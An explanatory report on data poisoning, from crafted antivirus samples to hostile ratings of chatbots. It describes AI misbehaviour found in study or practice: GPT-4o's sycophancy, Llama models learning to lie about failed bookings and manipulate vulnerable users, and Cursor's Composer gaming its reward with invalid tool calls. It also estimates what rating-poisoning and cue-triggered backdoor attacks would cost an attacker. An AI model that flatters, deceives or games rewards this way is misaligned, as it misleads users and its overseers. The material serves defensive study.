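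In a Reuters report published by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, Batchelder later recalled that it took him about six hours to work out why Microsoft was blocking printer software. By then the damage had spread beyond Microsoft. Batchelder and Jia note that many companies passed on the crafted files and wrote signatures for them, and that a partner that had copied a signature also had a false positive.

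The attacker needed remarkably little data. Harley and Canto put the number of new files that antivirus laboratories received in 2011 at hundreds of thousands a day. If Microsoft's intake was similar, the poisoning rate would have been well under 1% of one day's files even if all 300 had arrived together. In a spam filter like SpamBayes, honest messages can outweigh false ones. A system that writes signatures can produce a harmful rule from a single file, however many honest files surround it. (This follows from the design; Microsoft published no poisoning rate.)

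Independent analysis might not have helped either, because the crafted files contained fragments of several companies' signatures. Scanners that had never copied one another could all match their own signatures in the same file. Similarly, the forged Tor traffic could give many honest organisations the same false evidence.

The second wave began on 29 April and was still under way when Batchelder and Jia spoke in October. The attackers again used Tor to upload junk files to VirusTotal, this time about 2,000 of them, apparently aimed at Microsoft's narrower "static" signatures. These identified a file partly by a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. Microsoft's type of checksum is good at catching accidental errors, but an attacker can deliberately give two different files the same number. One junk file produced a signature that also matched VisualBoyAdvance, a legitimate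 program. Microsoft called this "almost" a false positive.

Batchelder and Jia assumed that the attacker was probing for weaknesses and might later combine them to block a chosen company's software. They searched three months of records for signs that this had already happened and found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive. They also looked for false data in the reports that customers' computers send to Microsoft and found no sign of it. Only one computer in 100,000 was reporting through Tor, and those computers sent less junk than others.

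### Contamination of a test set

Two of the crafted files reached the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that rates antivirus products. Its head, Andreas Marx, traced their route. Antivirus companies give files to services that collect them, and those services pass them on to testers and other companies. Testers select which files to use, but they still trust the companies that supplied them.

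A company that correctly ignored the two worthless files would have appeared to miss two pieces of malware. That would hardly have changed its score in a large test, but it gave companies a reason to flag such files. Batchelder and Jia warned that these useless detections could leave a company open to a later attack. A golden set has the same weakness as the antivirus test if its curators draw on the pool that supplies the training data, because the poison then counts as the right answer.

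### What Microsoft changed

Batchelder and Jia listed the following changes.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The system built broad signatures from the clean parts of crafted files | Detect such files automatically and write only static signatures for them |
| An attacker could make a different file match a static signature's checksum | Also require a match on SHA-1, a longer fingerprint that is much harder to imitate |
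| Customers' computers might send false reports | Monitor the reports for anomalies |
| Files seemed more important as companies passed them around | Require a statement of where each shared file came from; stop giving automatic "credit" for detections; raise awareness; set up a working group across companies |

The first two changes limit the damage from a bad file, with some drawbacks. A signature that matches only one file can't block the genuine program by mistake, but it will miss new variants of real malware.

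Attested sourcing, a form of provenance that requires senders to state where a shared file came from, deals with the problem earlier. It would have helped in both waves because Microsoft had never seen any of the crafted files in the wild. A company can vouch that it found a file on a customer's infected computer, but nobody can vouch for the origin of an anonymous upload, however many companies have since forwarded it. The method still depends on the sender's honesty, and a strict version would shut out the many genuine samples that strangers upload. Batchelder and Jia gave no figures for how well any of the changes worked.

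Removing "credit" for detections seems to have meant that the system stopped counting other companies' flags towards its own verdict. VirusTotal asked for something similar three years later. Its *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) reminded companies not to copy signatures without checking them. It also required companies that wanted others' results through its data service to put their own scanners on the public site.

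Copying continued anyway. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues studied how VirusTotal verdicts changed over time. According to *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), they rescanned 14,000 files every day for over a year and found five groups of scanners whose verdicts tended to change together. They concluded that copying was widespread in the industry.

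### Who attacked Microsoft?

Other companies had received crafted files too. Avast found a large number of doctored network drivers. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four a year, for about four years. The last wave came in early 2013. By then, AVG had improved its scanner and built filters to screen out the bad samples.

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab alleged the company had spent more than ten years tricking competitors into flagging harmless files, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. They said staff studied competitors' software to learn how to fool it, then anonymously sent doctored copies of common programs to VirusTotal. They also said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies for copying. Microsoft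 was allegedly a target because many of the smaller companies followed its verdicts.

Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, called the accusations against his company "complete nonsense" and wrote that it had been a victim itself. By his account, for several months before November 2012 it received dozens of slightly modified copies of the Steam gaming client, the QQ messaging program and a game centre from the Russian company Mail.ru. Someone had added malicious code to each copy, so the company's system correctly stored them as malicious. The false positives began only when the programs' real owners released updates, which the system blocked because they closely resembled the stored files.

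If that account is right, the poisoned data did no visible harm until an innocent company changed its software. A test against known clean programs at the time would have missed the problem because the updated software did not exist yet. The account also counts against Sharov's claim that a company which analyses every file itself can't be fooled this way, because Kaspersky Lab's system classified the modified files correctly and still misclassified the originals.

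The allegation is somewhat plausible. Kaspersky Lab had complained openly about copying, and the method the former employees described resembles what Microsoft found. But the former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec, a competitor, wrote that his company had investigated the attacks and that Kaspersky Lab was not among its suspects. The Register's *I've seen Kaspersky slap his staff with a walrus penis* suggested that the sources might have misunderstood the 2010 experiment. Kaspersky Lab's claim to have been a victim doesn't clear it, since the details come from its own founder.

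Industry representatives had discussed the attacks at a closed meeting in 2013. Eugene Kaspersky recalled that participants suspected either another antivirus company or a powerful malware author who was learning how to avoid detection. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" at the industry's expense. Batchelder had told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because he wanted to fix the weakness regardless of who had exploited it. Public evidence does not establish who attacked Microsoft.

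### Broken ransomware in 2020

A later case concerned machine learning more directly. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a real incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware used to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Someone had uploaded many samples to a file-sharing platform within a short time. The samples' code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time, the moment when a program is built from its source code. McAfee concluded that the unknown attacker had used a tool to produce mutated copies of one original.

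According to the entry's original version, *added VirusTotal case-study*, several companies began classifying the copies as part of the ransomware family, although most would not run. The attacker needed only the ability to upload files. Checking that each sample ran and behaved like ransomware would have removed most of the copies, but it would have required more computing and excluded some real malware that hides its behaviour during tests.

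The original entry also says that the copies poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models to recognise the family. That is a reasonable inference, since models trained on such files could learn traces of the mutation tool instead of features of the ransomware. But MITRE's summary doesn't include the number of files or any measurement of how a company's detection changed.

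## What has happened when chatbots learned from the public?

A chatbot that learns from its users accepts data from almost anyone. Some users are hostile and try to poison the model by teaching it bad behaviour. Others are sincere but reward answers that flatter or reassure them, even when a more candid answer would serve them better. The best-documented failure so far involved sincere users, who were not poisoning the model.

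### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young Americans. Within hours it was posting racist messages. According to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended it. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), where Peter Lee, a corporate vice-president, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

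The attackers needed only a Twitter account, but it is unclear whether they changed anything Tay had learned. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) reported that people got some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, while Tay generated other offensive replies itself. *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (eWeek) likewise reported that Tay parroted users at first and produced original messages later.

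The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay is not a confirmed case of poisoned training. Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. When a chatbot repeats a phrase on request, that isn't poisoning, because the model stays the same. An original insult is better evidence of learning, but a chatbot can also pick up a hostile tone from the current conversation.

### Finding the trolls among BlenderBot's users

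In 2022 Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online and planned to keep training it on conversations with the public. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways for a chatbot to learn from helpful users while ignoring "trolls", their word for careless or malicious ones.

The researchers began with a laboratory experiment in which they trained a safety classifier on only 200 messages, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" by the user who supplied it. There were roughly 20 users, who supplied about ten messages each. Half were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the labels were false. Crowdworkers had written the messages, but the researchers simulated the trolls.

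Most of the filters the researchers tested started with the same check. They split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this until every message had a prediction. One filter dropped each message whose label disagreed with the prediction. Another dropped everything from a user whose labels disagreed too often. A combined filter removed the worst users entirely and then removed suspicious messages from the rest.

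A gentler filter, called Soft PURR, gave each message a score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g,

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose that α is 0.5, that the filter drops scores below 0.5, and that the model gives a particular label a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the message scores 0.75 and stays. If they average 0.2, it scores 0.4 and goes.

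The table shows how often the finished classifier was wrong on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving equal weight to safe and unsafe ones.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half trolls, flipping labels | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 30% |
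| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging messages and users together worked best against trolls who flipped labels. This combined filter caught 83% of the troll data, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data. Losing honest data this way matters less when there is plenty of it.

The "gaslight" trolls wrote only unsafe messages, chose wording that was hard to recognise as unsafe, and labelled all of them safe. Against these trolls, every filter in the table made the classifier worse than using no filter. Another method, which blended the users' labels with the model's own predictions, neither helped nor did harm. Ju and colleagues suggested that part of the problem was that there were no correctly labelled examples of such messages. This is worrying because someone who wanted a safety classifier to miss unsafe messages would probably do what these trolls did.

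The researchers then studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in a sample to be of poor quality, and 42% of those (about 13% of the total) to be rude or inappropriate. In a test on 527 messages from 81 conversations, the researchers identified bad messages more accurately when they also considered what else the same person had written. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta planned to filter its future training data this way.

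The test on real conversations measured only whether the method could find bad messages, without retraining the chatbot. Ju and colleagues also didn't study whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of learning. Their method relies on each user having a history of contributions, so an attacker who used a new account for every contribution would leave nothing to average, although this is an inference from the method that they didn't test.

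### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Filters for trolls would have done little to stop ChatGPT from becoming more sycophantic three years later. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more likely to please users at the expense of good answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

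The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

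OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a sum with invented numbers shows how one signal can dilute another. Suppose that training rewards each answer with

R = P + w × U,

where P is the score from the primary signal, U is the score predicted from users' ratings and w is the weight of those ratings.

| Answer | P | U | R if w = 0 | R if w = 0.25 | R if w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 1.025 |
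| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 1.175 |

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.5. The primary signal itself is unchanged, but at w = 0.75 its share of the total weight has fallen from 100% to 57%.

The same sum shows why testing each change separately can mislead. The frank answer starts 0.3 ahead. If three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.12, any one alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but all three together put it behind.

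Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not test for it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns.

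The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to please users would do well on it.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

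OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. These changes could also help against poisoning because they add evidence that outside raters don't control, but none of them checks whether the ratings are honest.

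### What honest ratings reward

OpenAI gave no figures for the trade-off between pleasing users and serving them well. Han and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they studied heart reactions at Meta. They trained three versions of a model, each with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but a different weight for hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

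| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye over and over to people who hadn't finished talking. Hearts were so rare that the 28% gain came to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers.

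Bad advice may be harder to spot than repeated goodbyes, especially for the person who asked for it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over important decisions. Only 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, which users had often asked for.

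In a smaller set of conversations, people had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of them expressed continued belief, not regret. People who still believe what a chatbot told them have little reason to give it a thumbs-down, so ratings are unlikely to reveal this kind of harm. (That last step is an inference.)

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

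How far could this go if a developer optimised for users' approval and little else? Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the question in the laboratory with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and placed it in four kinds of conversation:

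- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits such as gambling or drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, and users tended to react badly to the news. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of making it.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead.
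- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

In each round of training, a second AI model played the user and rated the conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then made the liked responses more likely and the disliked ones less likely using KTO, a form of preference training that works with single ratings instead of comparisons between two answers. The updated model held the next round of conversations. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, and it also appeared in later tests of Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

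The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a more realistic mix of users, in which most gave sensible feedback and a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour almost exclusively with them. The result held even when the background information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

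That 2% is a share of users, not of the examples the model learned from. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-up. If every conversation with a vulnerable user had ranked that high, those users would have supplied 32% of the positive examples (2 / 6.25). This is an upper limit, not a measured figure, but it shows how selecting only the highest-ranked conversations can magnify a small group's influence.

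The outcome resembles a backdoor triggered by the user's personality, though nobody planted it. As with other backdoors, ordinary tests did not detect it. In the version where 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to stop the harmful advice in therapy conversations. They also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The second was to have another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

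In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the obviously harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. If the same holds for deliberate attacks, poisoned data could cause harm without looking harmful.

These experiments used simulated users, and some of the conditions were artificial. For instance, the booking tool failed every time, and users who followed harmful advice were pleased with the results. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often that happens in real products, where developers combine user ratings with other signals.

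### Which products learn from live use?

Developers have good reasons to keep collecting fresh data. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on annotators' preferences up to September 2024 did poorly on later ones. It predicted 56–58% of their choices in existing conversations and 50–51% in interactive chats, which is about chance. In a separate live test, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones increased engagement depth by 10.6%.

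Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has the fastest published cycle for updating a model from user feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. The version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often.

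In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. In this version, one false acceptance cancels out three honest rejections. An individual attacker would still be a tiny part of 400 million daily requests, except perhaps in work with an obscure programming library. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated, and nobody has reported such an attack.

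Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, also learns from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor tests each new version for serious regressions before release. It also reports that Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

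The Composer team argues that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because they want to finish their work and will notice if the model doesn't help. This is a reasonable defence against a model that exploits its reward, but it doesn't help against a dishonest user, who may want the model to get worse.

| Product | What it learns from | How often it changes | Published checks |
|---|---|---|---|
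| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | No screening for hostile users described |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | As often as every five hours | Automated tests before release; no screening for hostile users described |
| Meta's AI characters | Annotators' preferences, with help from thumbs-up and continued chats | Eight versions from August 2024 to April 2025 | Privacy and safety filters, removal of near-duplicates, a cap per character, human review |
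| ChatGPT, April 2025 update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other signals | Five major GPT-4o updates in about a year | Automated tests, expert testers, A/B tests; no screening for hostile users described |

Meta also compares the style of preferred and rejected answers to find quirks, such as too many emojis, that might be influencing the reward. This check could expose a clumsy campaign to promote a particular phrase, though Meta introduced it to deal with accidental patterns.

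*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that humans were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Human readers might notice a suspicious pattern that automated checks had missed, but users lose privacy when people read their chats.

None of these accounts from OpenAI, Meta and Cursor reports a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a model through live ratings. Han and colleagues mention adversarial feedback but don't describe an organised campaign or any resulting damage. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a developer that doesn't screen for hostile raters may not recognise an attack. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within days, when the change in behaviour was obvious across ordinary conversations. A change confined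 to one subject or one kind of user could easily go unnoticed for longer.

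## Can a few hostile users change a model by rating its answers?

In laboratory experiments reported in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), 200 false ratings were enough to change which of two statements a small language model chose as correct. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and give the answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as an ordinary chatbot user can. But those 200 ratings made up 10% of the data the model learned from, and a large service would have far more honest ratings.

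### How selective rating teaches a claim

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. An attacker can write prompts that the model sometimes answers falsely, then rate the false answers highly and the true ones poorly. If the developer trains on these ratings, the false answers become more likely, and the change may carry over to ordinary questions on the same subject.

Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO, the training method from Williams and colleagues' experiments on manipulation. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for single ratings because these are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. For each rated answer, it calculates

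loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)),

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. The symbols mean the following:

- f is the rating: +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- r is the natural logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability before training. It is 0 if the probability hasn't changed and 0.69 if it has doubled.
- z is the average of r over the answers that the current model gives to the same prompt. It measures how far the model has drifted overall, so r − z compares this answer's change with the general drift. (In practice, developers estimate z from a small batch of examples.)
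- β controls how soon further changes stop reducing the loss. Hillel and colleagues set it to 0.1.
- σ is the S-shaped curve from the reward-model formula, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before training, r and z are both 0, so every rated answer has a loss of 0.5. The loss falls when an upvoted answer becomes more likely or a downvoted answer becomes less likely, whether or not the answer is true.

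The attack works best when the model could easily give either answer. Suppose it gives the false answer with probability p and the true one otherwise. The attacker can upvote the false answer only when the model gives it. Each upvote shifts the model's preference roughly in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. The expected effect per attempt is therefore proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.05 when p is 5%, and zero when the model never gives the false answer. Downvoting the true answer follows the same pattern.

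KTO has some resistance to bad ratings, but not much against this attack. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that an example has little effect on training when r is very far from z, which can help if someone has upvoted an answer that the rest of the data strongly discourages. But the attacker's examples start with r at 0, like everyone else's, and there may be no other ratings to counteract them. When ratings of the same two answers conflict, a KTO update favours the majority, provided that thumbs-up and thumbs-down carry equal weight.

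### What 200 false ratings did

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 1,800 came from a public dataset and represented honest users, and the other 200 came from a simulated attacker. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. In others, the attacker promoted false financial news or code with a security flaw.

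The researchers tested each model in two ways. In one test, the model chose between a true and a false statement, or between secure and insecure code. In the other, it wrote its own answer, and another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answer contained the false lesson.

| False lesson | What the attacker controlled | False option chosen | False lesson in written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Prompts and ratings | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect found |
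| Invented animal | Prompts, ratings and answers | 97% | 93% |
| Financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect found |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

The 65% result came from prompts that more closely resembled the later test questions. Even so, an attacker who could also write the answers did much better. The poisoned models' scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably have missed the attack.

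The insecure code connected to a website without checking that the site was genuine, which could let someone intercept the data. This result is the most worrying because the flaw appeared in code the model wrote itself. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already knows how to do than to replace its knowledge with a new claim.

They also tested whether honest data would dilute the false financial news, and found that it reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the model chose the false story 85% of the time when the training data contained 2,000 clean examples and 73% when it contained 10,000. The count of 1,000 for the larger mixture comes from an earlier version of the paper. The 2026 version describes that mixture as 1:100, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples.

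The researchers informed major AI providers but tested no defence. A developer might counter the attack by discarding ratings of answers that mostly repeat what the user supplied, since the attacker's prompts have to steer the model towards a particular false answer. This would also remove honest ratings of translations, summaries and edits, and an attacker might find subtler prompts.

### Choosing a false statement and writing one

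Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the rise from 5% to 51% means the model went from nearly always rejecting the false claim to showing no clear preference. At 65% it had a moderate preference for the claim. The financial-news experiment started from a baseline of 34%, so the untrained model was already unreliable on that subject.

The false facts were much harder to plant in written answers. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with poisoning rates of 10% to 40%, and the model went back to its original answers. They got the false claims to appear in 16% of answers only by using 10,000 examples and poisoning half of them. That took 5,000 false ratings, 25 times as many as in the main experiment.

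A model can learn to rank one answer above another without becoming likely to write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found this gap with DPO, a form of preference training on pairs of answers, when an attacker wrote 10% of the pairs. The trained models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. On new prompts, however, they produced the behaviour the attacker wanted only 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another.

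Differences in training may explain part of the gap in Hillel and colleagues' results. For the two-way choices, they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to 0.0001, or 20 times the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for models of about this size. For the written answers, they lowered it to 0.00002 to keep the model from breaking down, and went through the data three times instead of once. A more cautious developer might see a smaller effect from the same 200 ratings.

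The reported effects were much smaller when the model was trained with DPO than with KTO. The DPO figures were 11% in two-way choices and 5% in written answers. *LLM Hypnosis* doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the total or the increase, but either would be far below the 51% and 65% reported for KTO. The abstract of the 2026 version, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, states that the effects persist under both methods. The DPO result is evidence that the weakness isn't unique to KTO, but it doesn't support the paper's description of the effects as "comparable".

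There is little evidence about larger models. Hillel and colleagues checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, which is about the same size as Zephyr. They also tested whether OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 would produce the false answers, and it did in 43% of 150 attempts. An attacker could therefore get false answers to upvote from a leading model, but the researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on the ratings. No independent replication on a larger model seems to have appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests that ratings can influence a large commercial model, but those ratings came from many users, most of them sincere.

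### Would the attack weaken refusals?

Hillel and colleagues didn't test whether false ratings could make a model comply with harmful requests. Such an attack would be harder because the attacker can only upvote a harmful answer after getting the model to produce one. If the model almost always refuses, p is close to zero and so is the effect of each attempt. The attacker would first need a jailbreak, and the developer might remove the resulting conversation before training.

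Some users respond positively after a model gives jailbroken answers, as in one real conversation included in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). This shows that harmful feedback exists in ordinary chat logs, but not that the user intended to poison a model or that any developer trained on the conversation.

An attacker might not need harmful answers to make a model less safe. In laboratory experiments, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that training a model to prefer helpful answers over refusals, using only harmless examples, also made it more likely to answer harmful requests. The examples looked like ordinary data for reducing unnecessary refusals, so a filter for dangerous content would have found nothing to remove. But this attacker wrote the preference pairs, which a user who only rates answers can't do. Whether ratings alone could have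 the same effect is an open question. It matters because honest users already tend not to reward refusals.

### Poisoning with prompts alone

An attacker might not need to rate anything. Some developers collect users' prompts, have the model generate new answers, and let a reward model score them. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) simulated users who exploit this process by submitting prompts that tend to produce toxic answers that the reward model still scores highly. Every prompt contained the same cue, such as a politician's name, so training rewarded toxic answers to prompts with that cue and created a backdoor.

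The researchers trained Meta's Llama-2 7B on 4,000 prompts. When 40 of the prompts (1%) were poisoned, their stronger method produced an average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.254 with the cue and 0.078 without it, or 227% higher with the cue. A simpler method produced scores of 0.138 and 0.109, or 27% higher with the cue. The original model scored 0.074 with the cue and 0.079 without it.

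These results are less solid than the headline figure suggests. With the stronger method, raising the poisoning rate to 5% reduced the toxicity score with the cue to 0.179, and even at 50% it was only 0.217, although more poison should have done more damage. In one experiment with a smaller model, random sentences containing the cue raised toxicity to 0.256, more than either set of crafted prompts did (0.235 and 0.199). Some of the variation may therefore be chance, or a side effect of training on any sentences that contain the cue.

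The attack also depends on the reward model failing to detect toxic answers. Chen and colleagues used fairly small toxicity or sentiment classifiers as reward models. They suggested checking high-scoring answers with several reward models and discarding any that at least one model flags as harmful, but didn't test this. They also expected attacks on the latest commercial models to need much more data, partly because those models reject many of the prompts.

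### How many ratings would an attacker need?

Suppose a service trains on a million ratings per update, the size of the dataset Han and colleagues built from heart reactions. The number of ratings an attacker would need depends greatly on whether the attack requires the same share of the data as in the laboratory experiments or only the same number of examples.

| Laboratory result | Poisoned examples | Needed in a million if the share matters | Needed if only the number matters |
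|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal chosen 51% or 65% of the time | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 100,000 | 200 |
| Insecure code in 60% of written answers | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 100,000 | 200 |
| False financial news chosen 73% of the time | 1,000 of 11,000 (9%) | 91,000 | 1,000 |
| False facts in 16% of written answers | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxic answers when a cue is present | 40 of 4,000 prompts (1%) | 10,000 prompts | 40 prompts |

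Chen and colleagues note that users contributed an average of about 38 prompts each to the data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If an attacker's accounts each supplied 38 ratings, 200 ratings would take six accounts and 100,000 would take about 2,700. A few hostile users could therefore be enough if the attack needed only 200 ratings, but far too few if it needed 100,000. Even needing 2,700 accounts might not deter an organised group, since Microsoft accused spammers of opening millions at Hotmail. Limits per account would make the attack harder.

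The dilution experiment suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. When the clean data grew from 2,000 examples to 10,000, the poisoning rate fell from 33% to 9%, but the false story's lead over its 34% baseline fell only from 51 to 39 percentage points. Hillel and colleagues argue that unrelated honest ratings do little to cancel the attacker's consistent message. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about attackers who can write training text. But a million ratings is about 90 times the largest mixture in the dilution experiment, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

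Theory hasn't settled the matter either. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that an attacker who adds new preference data may need a large amount of it, while one who can reverse carefully chosen existing labels may need much less. A user who rates their own conversations adds data and can't change other people's labels, so this case seems closer to the first kind of attack.

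How developers select and train on ratings could also change the answer. If a developer trains once on all one million ratings, with the same settings as in the laboratory, 200 false ratings might have a similar total effect. If it trains on a random sample of 10,000, only about two of the false ratings will remain. Removing near-duplicates, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta, could also eliminate many false ratings, because the simulated attacker used only a few prompt patterns.

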